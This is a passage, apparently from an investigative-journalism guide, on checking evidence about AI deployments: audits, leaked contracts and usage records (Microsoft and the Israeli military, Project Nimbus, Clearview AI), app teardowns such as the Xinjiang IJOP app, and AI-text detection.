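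IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to feedback, with 11 software releases in the past year, and that 230 hospitals used it. The most alarming example in the slides was a recommendation to give a patient with severe bleeding a drug that can cause fatal haemorrhage. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this came from a system test, not a real patient's care. The slides mentioned no harm to patients, so they are good evidence that Watson produced unsafe advice but not that anyone followed it.

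Details can change when someone retells a story. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), which summarizes the second investigation, says that the invented cases used to train Watson came from engineers. The original article says that doctors and engineers compiled them together.

### The MD Anderson audit

MD Anderson Cancer Center, a public hospital in Houston, worked with IBM on a separate Watson system, the Oncology Expert Advisor. In 2015 the Washington Post quoted an MD Anderson doctor who called Watson's ability to summarise a patient's history "amazing". University of Texas auditors later found that the project had cost about $62 million ($39 million to IBM and $23 million to the consultancy PwC) and that the system was not in clinical use as of September 2016. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but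 Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the audit on the IBM agreement then in force, which prohibited using the system to treat patients except for testing. The doctor's praise may well have been sincere, but readers could easily have thought it meant that the hospital routinely used the system.

Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017) presents "not ready" as the auditors' verdict on Watson, although the words came from the IBM agreement. The auditors did not evaluate the system's scientific or functional capabilities, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. IBM made the same point in its defence, then cited the audit to claim that Watson had achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer decision support. If the auditors didn't test the system, they presumably got that figure from someone else.

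The STAT reporters learned some of what the audit could not explain by interviewing Lynda Chin, who had led the project. She said her team spent countless hours teaching Watson to cope with the abbreviations, errors and shorthand in medical records. Watson also lacked data on enough patients to find new patterns. Chin had a reason to emphasise technical problems, since the auditors had flagged several violations of procurement rules under her leadership. But IBM's executives, who had reason to play them down, also acknowledged that Watson for Oncology needed better links to medical records and more patient data.

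The project had also avoided some of the hospital's usual checks. Engadget reports that payments to IBM were just low enough not to need board approval, and that the IT department had reportedly not approved the project.

### How city employees buy AI

Spending limits also let AI purchases escape review in US cities, though the sums are usually much smaller. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024 and lasting 60 to 90 minutes each. The researchers started with contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more. Employees spoke more openly to researchers whom a colleague had recommended, and one said their department was wary of studies led by strangers. The drawback was that the sample leaned towards large cities.

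The researchers let participants choose pseudonyms, altered their job titles and hid exact dollar amounts. Two people coded each transcript separately, then met to resolve their differences. The researchers also checked what they heard against city documents. For example, after several employees mentioned spending limits, they looked up the limits in each city's procurement handbook.

The researchers concluded that cities get most AI without a formal competition. When a city bought a cheap tool with a card or used another government's contract, it often accepted the existing terms, so any protections it had written for AI purchases might not apply. Six participants also said they had struggled to switch off AI features that vendors had added to products they depended on, such as office software.

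Three of the cities had set up separate AI reviews, which could cover free and cheap tools. An employee in one said the city's central purchasing system made staff "pretty confident" of catching any AI product. Because that is a belief about the system, a good interviewer would ask which tool it last caught.

The study's "most" is also an inference from interviews, not a count of purchases. Most participants worked in IT or innovation departments, and some said they could not see what other departments bought with small sums. Their accounts are good evidence that such unseen purchases exist, but measuring them would require the card statements and software lists of the departments that made them.

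## Checking and using leaked contracts and internal files

Some insiders who agree to an interview also hand over documents. For some deployments, such as those in military intelligence, these are the only written record available. Public records give only a partial picture of the US military's spending on AI, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute.

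### Is the file genuine?

Suppose a stranger emails an investigator a spreadsheet that seems to come from the maker of NoteClerk, an invented product. For each police customer, it lists the number of licences and the number of drafts generated in June. The row for Harlow Ferry shows 40 licences and 212 drafts.

Checking a leaked file starts with who made it, who could open it and how it reached the sender. A former sales manager who can explain which system produced the spreadsheet is more credible than someone who found it on a forum. The original file is worth requesting because each copy can lose information and gives someone a chance to alter it.

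The original file should contain metadata, the details that software stores with a file, such as its author and creation date. Metadata can expose a careless forgery, such as a spreadsheet of June figures last saved in May. But anyone can edit metadata, and copying a file can reset its dates, so metadata that looks right proves little. The contents should also be consistent, with totals that add up and customer numbers in the same format as those on the company's real invoices.

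The investigator can then compare the file with known facts. Harlow Ferry's purchase order also shows 40 licences, but a forger could have looked that up. A match is much stronger evidence if the detail was not public when the file arrived. The investigator could request the June usage report from the town's police without mentioning the leak. If the report shows 212 drafts, the row is almost certainly genuine. Someone could still have altered other rows of a real file, so it is best to check every row the story depends on.

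People named in a file can often confirm it. If the leak includes an email to a police chief, the investigator should ask what the chief discussed with the company in the month it was sent before showing the chief the email, because someone who has just read it may simply agree with it.

The company's response can also be evidence. If it replies "Those figures are out of date," it has conceded that the figures exist. It concedes nothing by staying silent or saying "We don't comment on stolen documents." A specific denial is more useful because the investigator can check it.

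### What different files prove

A genuine file can still be weak evidence for a particular claim.

| File | Level of claim it usually supports | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | Bought | Readers mistake permitted uses for actual ones |
| Customer list | Bought, if it excludes trials and prospects | Some customers have left or never paid |
| Internal message | Any level, depending on what the writer knew | A plan or a boast passes for an event |
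| Usage table | Used | Readers guess the purpose from the quantity |

Clearview AI's leaked customer list, for example, needed checking customer by customer. Among leaked files, messages vary the most in how reliable they are as evidence. A NoteClerk salesperson's message that Harlow Ferry "loves the product" would be poor evidence that anyone there uses it. A support engineer's message about an error in an officer's draft last Tuesday would be much better evidence.

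### Usage figures from the war in Gaza

In January 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly reported on leaked commercial records from Israel's Defense Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. The records showed that dozens of army units had bought services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*. The trade publication DCD summarised the usage figures. Drop Site News also obtained documents, which are described in TechCentral.ie's *Leaked documents reveal close ties between Microsoft and Israeli military* (2025).

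The Associated Press followed in February with *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), which drew on internal company data and documents. The reporters also interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, according to the Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*.

| What rose | By how much | Compared with | Reported by |
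|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | 60%, on average over the first six months of the war | The four months before the war | DCD |
| Cloud storage | More than 155% by April 2024 | June 2023 | TechCentral.ie |
| Data stored | Doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024 | Apparently the eve of the October 2023 attack | Mednick and colleagues |
| AI and machine-learning tools | To 64 times the earlier level | September 2023 | DCD |
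| Microsoft and OpenAI AI | To nearly 200 times the earlier level in March 2024 | Before the week leading up to the attack | Mednick and colleagues |

The storage figures cover different periods and one is an average, so they don't necessarily conflict. The two AI figures may also count different tools.

The 200-fold rise doesn't show on its own how heavily the army used AI. It could mean going from 10 requests a week to 2,000, or from a million to 200 million. The 13.6 petabytes is more informative because it is an actual quantity. An investigator who obtains a usage table should publish the starting quantity and every month's figure where it is safe.

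The company data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI's models, but not which models. This fits Drop Site's documents, in which translation tools and the Azure OpenAI service made up nearly 75% of the military's use. The two sets of figures may not independently confirm each other, since both could come from the same internal records.

The AP reporters had to interview people to learn what the tools were for. An Israeli intelligence officer told them that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate information from mass surveillance, including phone calls, and that analysts could check this information against the army's own targeting systems. One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. This is evidence that machine translation affected targeting, but the account doesn't identify the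 translation software, so it doesn't support the claim that a Microsoft or OpenAI product caused a mistake.

The Israeli military said that AI tools made its intelligence more accurate and that analysts examined targets independently. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military. This could be true even though the documents show the military buying OpenAI's models, because it bought them through Microsoft's Azure. An investigator who gets a denial like this should ask separately about sales through other companies.

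### Microsoft's first review

Microsoft declined to comment to the AP, but in May it published a blog post, which Fortune (2025) describes as unsigned. Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it sold the Defense Ministry cloud and AI services, including translation. It also said that an internal review and an unnamed outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its Azure and AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents.

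In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. The review could not rule out harm in either place.

### The files on Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and the same two partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. They had leaked internal Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

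The documents and the interviews supported different parts of the story. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. They also described daily contact between Microsoft and Unit 8200, and a company estimate that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. But they did not show how much of the data was Unit 8200's, and they do not appear to have stated the project's ultimate goal.

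Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the collection to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several insisted it had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

The article equates the 11,500 terabytes to roughly 200 million hours of audio. That is about 58 megabytes an hour, around twice what a standard digital phone line carries. The comparison illustrates the amount of data and is not a count of recorded calls.

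Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. After publication, the Israeli military said that Microsoft "is not and has not been" working with it on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied the Defense Ministry with cloud services.

#### The second review

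Nine days after the article appeared, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, saying that the article had raised "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September, the company's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

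This is unusually good corroboration, because Microsoft had strong reasons to deny the story and could check its own records. It is only partial, though, because the reviewers looked at financial statements, emails and other business records but not at the customer's files. Their evidence shows that the ministry stored data in the Netherlands, but the claim that the data included phone calls still rests on the journalists' sources. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticises the review for not examining the contents of the files.

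Microsoft's reason was customer privacy, which is a serious concern. A hospital or a newspaper would not want its cloud provider to read its files whenever someone made an allegation. But the policy means that a review of this kind can't establish what a customer stored.

The National (2026) reported that the inquiry ended in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that the factual findings had not changed since September. It also cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, so Microsoft's withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance.

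#### Why the first review missed it

The first review addressed a broad question about harm, while in the second, reviewers had a named unit, a place and a type of file to look for. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

The first review may also have relied on the wrong people. Arab News' *Microsoft investigates ties with IDF after investigation reveals mass surveillance program* relays the Guardian's report that the "no evidence" finding was based on assurances from staff in Israel, and that executives later suspected some of them of hiding details. The Institute for Human Rights and Business article *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) presents this as almost settled, concluding that "those who knew most told the least". The public evidence is weaker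 than that, consisting mainly of anonymous accounts of what executives suspected. In its summary, Microsoft accuses nobody but promises clearer guidance for employees who hold security clearances in some countries, which would make sense if clearances had stopped some staff from telling headquarters what they knew.

IHRB also argues that outside journalism, not whistle-blowing, led Microsoft to act. The two are hard to separate here, because the journalists relied on Microsoft's internal documents and on sources who included company insiders.

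A company's statement that it found "no evidence" is only as reliable as the search behind it. Before relying on one, an investigator should find out which records the reviewers opened, whom they interviewed, what question they were answering and who wrote the published version. In May 2026, EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft to release the investigation's findings. The document published in June was Microsoft's own summary.

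### The terms of Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military, under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. Google has repeatedly said that the ministries using its cloud agree to its terms of service, which prohibit uses that can cause death or serious harm.

The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) compared Google's claims about the contract with an internal email and a public document. In the email, from December 2020, a Google lawyer warned executives that if the company won, it would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Google had not yet won the contract, so the email shows only the terms the lawyer expected.

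The public document is stronger evidence because anyone can check it without having to trust a leaker. It is a 63-page overview of the contract that the Israeli government posted on its own procurement site. According to the overview, the government adjusted the suppliers' service agreements, and the adjusted terms are "the only terms that shall apply".

The overview contradicts Google's claim that its general terms govern the contract. It does not prove that the contract has no limits, because the adjusted terms, which Israel's Finance Ministry calls confidential, might keep some of Google's prohibitions. Google told The Intercept that nothing had changed and declined to respond to the wording about adjusted terms.

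The Guardian later obtained leaked Finance Ministry documents that included a finalised version of the contract, according to The Wire. The documents reportedly bar the companies from restricting how Israel uses the services, which makes it less likely that Google's prohibitions survived. The Jerusalem Post describes another term, a "winking mechanism", under which a company forced to give Israeli data to a foreign country uses a coded money transfer to tell Israel which country it was. The contract is evidence that the companies agreed to do this, but proving that either of them ever did it would take a payment record.

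Asking the companies has produced little. EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026) reports that Amazon ignored EFF's letters about Nimbus, and that Google promised answers but had given no meaningful ones more than a year later.

### Hacked and volunteered files

An employee who volunteers a file can usually explain what it is and answer questions, whereas a hacker may be anonymous and may never have worked with the system that produced the file. Many journalists will use both kinds of material, but using hacked data is much more controversial.

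Opponents of publishing hacked files argue that publicity rewards break-ins and encourages more of them. Hacked files also tend to include the private messages of people who have done nothing of public interest. The hacker may be working for a government or competitor that chose the target and the timing, in which case the journalist is helping with someone else's campaign. A few forged pages are also easy to hide among thousands of real ones.

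Defenders of using hacked files reply that the public's interest in a document does not depend on how it got out. If the files are already online, the company's rivals and foreign governments can read them, and a journalist who refuses to look keeps only the public uninformed. Some misconduct might never come out without a hack. For example, the 2011 plans for a campaign against critics and unions became public because hackers obtained them.

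US law gives publishers some protection. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a radio host was not liable for broadcasting an illegally intercepted phone call about a public issue, because he had played no part in the interception. Other countries' laws differ, and an investigator who handles hacked files needs legal advice early.

Those who defend using hacked files have the better case when the misconduct is serious, no other source is available and the investigator had nothing to do with the hack. The argument that using such files encourages break-ins is much stronger if the investigator pays for them, suggests a target or promises coverage in advance. It often helps to treat a hacked file as a lead. If it names a contract with a public body, a records request may produce a copy that the investigator can use instead.

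Volunteered files can mislead even when they are genuine, because the sender chooses what to leave out. Suppose a former NoteClerk employee leaks an email in which a manager proposes hiding the product's error rate from customers. If the manager's boss rejected the idea an hour later, a story based on that email alone would wrongly suggest that the company adopted it. The investigator should ask for the whole thread, look for missing attachments and give the company a chance to supply the rest.

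### Protecting people and publishing documents

A company can often trace a leak. Its systems may record who opened a file, and it may have given each employee a copy with slightly different wording or spacing. Describing a document to the company is therefore safer than sending it, and paraphrasing is sometimes safer than quoting. The investigator should also ask the source how many people had access. If only three did, even a summary could identify the source.

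Some details about anonymous sources are safer to publish than others. +972 Magazine told readers a fair amount without identifying anyone by giving the number of sources and saying they came from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

People named in the files need protection too. A chief executive's part in a deal is usually fair to report, but a junior engineer's name rarely adds anything. The Intercept named the lawyer who wrote the Nimbus email, although most readers would have learned as much from the job title. Call recordings, police reports and customer chats are even more sensitive, and an investigator may have good reason not to copy them.

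The case for publishing the document itself is strongest when the story depends on exact wording, as with contract terms, because readers can check whether the investigator has left out a qualification. The investigator should first remove metadata, private details and anything that could help an attacker break into a system. If the layout or wording could still expose the source, a retyped extract is safer, though readers then have to trust the copy. A usage table is easier to publish safely because the investigator can rebuild it from the monthly totals and withhold the original file.

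## Examining the app or product itself

An investigator who has a copy of a product can examine it without help from customers, insiders or records officers. The findings need careful wording because code feels like proof even when it shows only what a programmer once intended.

### How a teardown works

Suppose the maker of NoteClerk, the invented report-writing assistant, offers a phone version in an ordinary app store, and an investigator wants to know which company's model writes the drafts.

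The investigator first downloads the app from the official store and notes the version number and date, which shows that the maker offered that version. Some apps, such as Mobile Fortify, are meant only for an agency's own staff, and a copy from an insider needs the same checks as any other leaked file. One such check is to examine the app's digital certificate, which works as the developer's signature.

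Widely available tools can unpack an app's files and turn much of the program back into readable code. The easiest parts to read are text strings, such as button labels, error messages and the names of data fields. A button labelled "Draft arrest report" would show that someone wrote that feature, but not that it works or that any officer has used it. The app must also declare its permissions, such as access to the microphone. If NoteClerk lists the microphone, it can ask the user for permission to record, but the user may refuse, or the app may never use the microphone.

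Most apps also contain ready-made components from other companies. Exodus, a free tool, lists the known trackers in Android apps, and comparing its results for two versions of an app can show whether any were added or removed. Android Authority found that Nova Launcher, a home-screen app, gained trackers after a company bought it. According to the privacy site Techlore, an app nearly always uses the trackers it contains. One exception is Tor Browser, a browser designed for anonymity. Exodus finds three trackers in it, but the Tor Project says that they came with the Firefox code on which it builds the browser, and that it has disabled all of them. Exodus may also miss trackers, because it recognises only the components on its list.

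The code usually contains server addresses too. If NoteClerk's code includes an OpenAI address, its programmers probably connected it to OpenAI at some point, perhaps only for a test. If it doesn't, OpenAI could still be the supplier, because NoteClerk's own server may pass the text on to OpenAI.

The last step is to run the app on one's own phone and account, using made-up data, and watch its network traffic. iPhones have a built-in App Privacy Report that lists the domains each app contacts. A recorded contact is much better evidence than an address in a file, because it shows that the connection happened. Encryption usually hides what the app sent. Debugging tools can sometimes show the contents on the investigator's own device, but if an app blocks them, the investigator should stop. The results apply only to the version, account and day tested.

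None of this shows that a particular customer bought the product. A teardown of an app from a public store supports "offered" on the five-level scale and reveals a good deal about the product.

### A police app in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to collect data on residents and decide whom to investigate. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a Human Rights Watch report published in May 2019, examines in detail the phone app that connects officers to the platform.

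Human Rights Watch was researching the platform through procurement documents when it found that anyone could download the app. In *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019), an interview published by the group, its researcher Maya Wang explains how they checked that the app was real. The app's certificate named the company HBFEC and matched that of another HBFEC app on a Chinese government website. HBFEC then belonged to the state military contractor that procurement documents identified as the platform's developer. Someone who knew the police app also recognised screenshots of it.

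At first, Wang could see phrases in the text strings such as "religious atmosphere" and "package delivery" but not how they fitted together. Human Rights Watch brought in Cure53, a Berlin security company, whose staff could read the code but not the Chinese. Some terms also required local knowledge. For example, a contact in Xinjiang had to explain that "followers of Six Lines" referred to certain religious scholars. The team never logged in or connected to the police servers.

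The app's data fields let officers record a person's height, blood type and politics, and whether the person belonged to one of 36 suspicious "person types" or used any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. One screen showed unusual electricity use and offered a menu of explanations, such as renovation work. The code listed three responses for people the system had picked out at checkpoints: collect information, hold for interrogation or arrest immediately.

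A field for blood type proves the designers wanted officers to be able to record it, but not that any officer did. Human Rights Watch's evidence of use came from official media reports and interviews with people who had left Xinjiang. One woman said police had phoned her mother and accused her of lying about how long she had had her phone number. The app helps explain why officers asked such odd questions.

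The code also contained two invented cases, including a "suspicious person" named Zhang San who "repeatedly appeared in inappropriate locations". Zhang San is a stock name, like John Smith. Human Rights Watch labelled both cases as mock examples, but a less careful investigator could have published them as real police files.

The central system remained "largely a black box". Much of it seemed to follow simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. Human Rights Watch couldn't tell from the app whether more advanced analysis lay behind the rules, which is what an investigator interested in AI would most want to know.

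Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) graded each of its 24 findings by how strongly the code pointed to a human rights violation. It marked three "Proven", one "Evident", 15 "Assumed" and five "Unclear". One of the unclear findings concerned code for looking up books, which Human Rights Watch suspected police might use to check for banned titles. Cure53 found that nothing else in the app used this code. The code's label matches a free barcode-scanning library, so it probably came with that library. Other investigators would do well to grade their findings the same way, since a plain list would make guesses look as solid as the rest.

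#### The Megvii correction

Human Rights Watch made a serious mistake about one component of the app. The first version of its report stated that the app used Face++, a face-recognition product from the Chinese company Megvii, to check whether a person matched the photo on an ID card. The report included Megvii's denial of any relationship with the platform. On 27 May, Megvii contacted Human Rights Watch again and said its access logs showed that the Face++ account in the code had never been active. Human Rights Watch then independently confirmed that the code was inoperable and corrected the report.

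The app contained a function for comparing faces with ID photos. It also contained Face++ code, but in the login function. The first version seems to have combined these two accurate observations into a false one. Dai sets the original wording beside the correction in *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*.

Nobody has publicly explained how the code got there. According to the Press Herald, Megvii told reporters that the military contractor had a Face++ licence for other services, such as paying bills. Programmers might have reused code from one of those services, or tried Face++ and dropped it.

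The error spread quickly. The Press Herald's story stated as fact that the app "uses" Megvii's technology, and Good Morning America (2019) corrected its own story in June. The error mattered for Megvii because the company was considering a share sale of up to $1 billion. The US government was also reportedly considering adding it to a list of banned companies, according to BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*.

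Before naming a supplier, an investigator should check whether the rest of the program calls the component and whether it runs when someone opens the relevant screen. Neither check shows whether the supplier's account is live, but the supplier can see this in its logs. Megvii complained that it had not seen Human Rights Watch's full report before publication. If Human Rights Watch had described the login code to Megvii in advance, the company might have checked its logs in time.

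### DeepSeek's login page

In February 2025 Feroot Security, a Canadian company, found scrambled code in the web login page of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models also appear in military purchase notices. The deciphered code contained links to login and identity systems belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that US regulators had barred from the American market. The Associated Press asked two academics to check the finding, and both confirmed that the links were there (Tau, 2025, *Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile*).

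Neither Feroot nor the academics saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. One of the academics, Joel Reardon, thought the code was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in. If it served only China Mobile's subscribers, for instance, a tester in Canada would never trigger it. Feroot's chief executive found it "hard to believe that something like this was accidental". The code probably was deliberate, but a login option for Chinese customers would be fairly ordinary. The scrambling is also weak evidence of bad intent, since companies also scramble code to stop rivals copying it.

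The evidence therefore shows that the page could contact China Mobile, not that it sent anyone's data there. Some coverage blurred this distinction, such as a Windows Central headline that said DeepSeek was "reportedly sending" user data to the company, above an article that said its code "could share" it. Fortune (2025) reported that two members of Congress had announced a bill against DeepSeek within a day of the AP report. They had other grounds for concern, since DeepSeek's privacy policy acknowledged that it stored data in China.

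Testing from inside China with a Chinese phone number could have extended the finding, as could testing the phone app, which the researchers did not examine.

### Cursor and Kimi

Network traffic can reveal which model a product is built on. In March 2026, the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn found this out within hours by running Cursor's traffic through a debugging tool on a local computer. The model's identifier in one request included "kimi-k2p5-rl".

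The identifier alone did not prove which model Cursor had used, because Cursor could have called the model anything, but an American company had little reason to put a Chinese rival's name on its own work. Fynn joked that the company should "at least rename the model ID". A Cursor vice-president acknowledged the connection the same day, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access through an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then named Kimi K2.5 as the base model.

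Fynn went too far in concluding that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" (reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward). Cursor had also trained the model further on a large amount of code. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to Cursor, only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the Kimi base. The identifier was good evidence of where the model came from, but not of how much Cursor had changed it.

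The discovery also depended on luck. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection on its previous model and soon blocked it again. Anyone who tried to repeat Fynn's test a few weeks later would probably have failed, so it is important to save the evidence at once and have a second person reproduce the test. By the next version, Composer 2.5, the base model was public knowledge, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* names it as Kimi K2.5 again.

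### AI-written text in public documents

A model also leaves traces in what people publish with it. In a July 2026 pilot study, Atkinson and O'Bryan looked for AI-written text in 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four US sources. They compared documents from 2024 to April 2026 with a sample from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a document into passages, classifies each one and reports the share classified as AI-generated.

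| Source | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 | Documents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper | 0% | 16% | 14% | 100 |
| China's internet regulator | 1% | 7% | 13% | 100 |
| China's science ministry | 0% | 4% | 11% | 42 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 0% | 4% | 10% | 35 |
| News from DARPA, a US military research agency | 0% | 4% | 8% | 13 |
| US *Federal Register*, AI-related documents | 0% | 0% | 1% | 86 |
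| White House science office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5 |

The percentages are the average share of each document's text that Pangram flagged. A score of 10% could mean that a tenth of the documents came entirely from a chatbot, or that every document contained a little AI text. The other three Chinese sources, all from the central government's website, scored 1% or less in 2026. Only the first four rows show a statistically significant signal for that year. DARPA's 8% is based on 13 documents and could be chance, and the five documents from the White House office are too few to rule out AI use there.

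The 2021 documents provide a rough check on Pangram's error rate, which the study does not measure directly. Pangram should have flagged nothing in them, and it flagged 1% or less in every source. False alarms at that rate could explain only a small part of the regulator's 13%. This check can't show how much AI text Pangram missed, especially where someone had reworded it. It also can't rule out that officials have begun to write more like chatbots, or that a source now publishes different kinds of documents.

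Three of the four significant results come from Chinese text, on which Pangram has had little independent testing. The low scores for 2021 are reassuring because they show that the detector doesn't simply mistake official Chinese prose for AI writing. Pangram also helped fund the study, which is a reason to replicate it with another detector.

Even a correct score is weak evidence of who used the AI. Officers and outside researchers write most of the essays in *Military Review*, so a flagged essay may mean only that one author used a chatbot at home. The method also can't yet reliably identify the model, so the *PLA Daily* result is not evidence that the newspaper uses DeepSeek. The Bellingham grant letter was a much stronger case because reporters could compare it with the chatbot's output.

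Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend using the scores to decide where to look more closely, and warn against making confident claims about single documents. For example, if an American agency's score jumped one spring, an investigator could request its staff's chatbot logs from those months.

### Hidden servers, changing products and the law

Most commercial AI products run their model on the company's servers rather than the user's device. An investigator can't examine the model's training data, its weights or any instructions the server adds to a request. Asking the product many questions can show how it behaves, but the company may change the model or its instructions without updating the app, and two testers may get different versions on the same day. Investigators therefore need to date each finding and save the inputs and outputs behind it.

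An old copy of an app may not match the version in use. The Xinjiang app that Human Rights Watch studied was almost 18 months old when the report appeared, and the police could have changed it by then. Apps can also contain dormant code for an unreleased product, which can look like evidence of a current one. Until someone has seen the feature run, "the app contains code for face recognition" is safer than "the app uses face recognition".

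Legal risk rises when an investigator goes from reading a copy of the app to contacting someone else's server. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act both make unauthorised access to a computer a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the US law fairly narrowly, holding that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken it because he was entitled to use the database. That reasoning would not protect an investigator who borrowed an officer's password to look inside NoteClerk.

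In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy does not stop a company from suing, and a court might not count a journalist's project as security research. Many terms of service forbid reverse engineering, and a company that finds a violation can close the account or sue for breach of contract. EU law gives someone with a lawful copy of a program some freedom to observe and test it as it runs, whatever the licence says, but is stricter about decompiling the code. An investigator should get legal advice before accepting the terms, since creating a test account may form the contract.

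## How reliable each method is: Clearview AI as a test

Outsiders can rarely tell how often a method of investigation gives the wrong answer, because only the company knows who used its product. Clearview AI, a New York start-up that sells face recognition to police, is an exception because its usage data leaked in 2020. An officer uploads a photo of an unknown person, and the software searches more than three billion images copied from websites and returns likely matches, with links to the pages they came from. Clearview isn't a frontier developer, but reporters, lawyers and regulators investigated it with all five methods, and the other results can be checked against the leaked data.

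### From 200 agencies to 1,803

In 2019 MuckRock, a site that helps people file records requests, and the advocacy group Open The Government asked large US police departments for contracts, invoices, policies and emails about face recognition. The requests covered the technology in general, so they could turn up a little-known company. Atlanta released the first records on Clearview, followed by Gainesville, Florida, and Clifton, New Jersey. The Clifton emails showed that officers liked being able to search for people in the field without telling them. According to an Atlanta record from August 2019, about 200 agencies were using Clearview.

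In January 2020 the New York Times published an exposé that drew on these records. Clearview told the newspaper that more than 600 law enforcement agencies used its software.

There were good reasons to doubt this. That month BuzzFeed News searched GovSpend, a commercial database of government purchases, and found only 12 police deals with Clearview. The company had also misled police about its successes. An email to agencies in all 50 states suggested that Clearview had identified a terrorism suspect in the New York subway, but the NYPD said it had found him with its own system.

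But 600 was probably too low. In February 2020, BuzzFeed News reported on leaked Clearview logs that listed about 2,900 institutions, with each one's number of log-ins and searches and the date of its last search. People at 2,228 of them, in 27 countries, had opened an account and run at least one search, for a total of nearly 500,000 searches. A later count, from company data that also ended that month, found 1,803 US public bodies. Some were schools or health organisations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the 12 deals in the purchase database come to less than 1% of that total.

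Clearview's lawyer said that the "illegally obtained information" contained "numerous inaccuracies", but didn't identify any. The lawyer's claim that the information was obtained illegally is evidence that it came from the company.

### How many denials were false

A false denial is an untrue statement that no records exist or that a tool was not used. BuzzFeed News asked all 1,803 public bodies whether their staff had used Clearview, which gives an unusually good measure of how common false denials are. The table uses counts that BuzzFeed News published in April 2021, except for the count of 97 unclear replies, which comes from the trade publication ID Tech Wire (2021).

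| Final answer | Public bodies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed that staff had used or tested Clearview | 337 | 19% |
| Denied it | 210 | 12% |
| Replied without saying yes or no | 97 | 5% |
| Did not reply | 1,159 | 64% |

Officials at 69 bodies had first denied any use, then looked again and found some. The four groups in the table already add up to 1,803, so the 69 must belong to one of them, almost certainly the group that confirmed use. The lowest share of first denials that were false is therefore:

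- First denials: 210 + 69 = 279
- Denials known to be false: 69
- Lowest share: 69 ÷ 279 = 24.7%, or about a quarter

This calculation generously assumes that all 210 bodies that stuck to their denials were right. The Bergen County Sheriff's Office in New Jersey, for example, denied using Clearview, but the data lists more than 7,800 searches by its staff, which is hard to explain as a clerical error.

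It also assumes that none of the 97 bodies with unclear replies had started with a denial. If all of them had, and every one of those denials was true, the share would fall to 69 out of 376, or 18%. If the 210 already included the 69, the share would rise to 33%.

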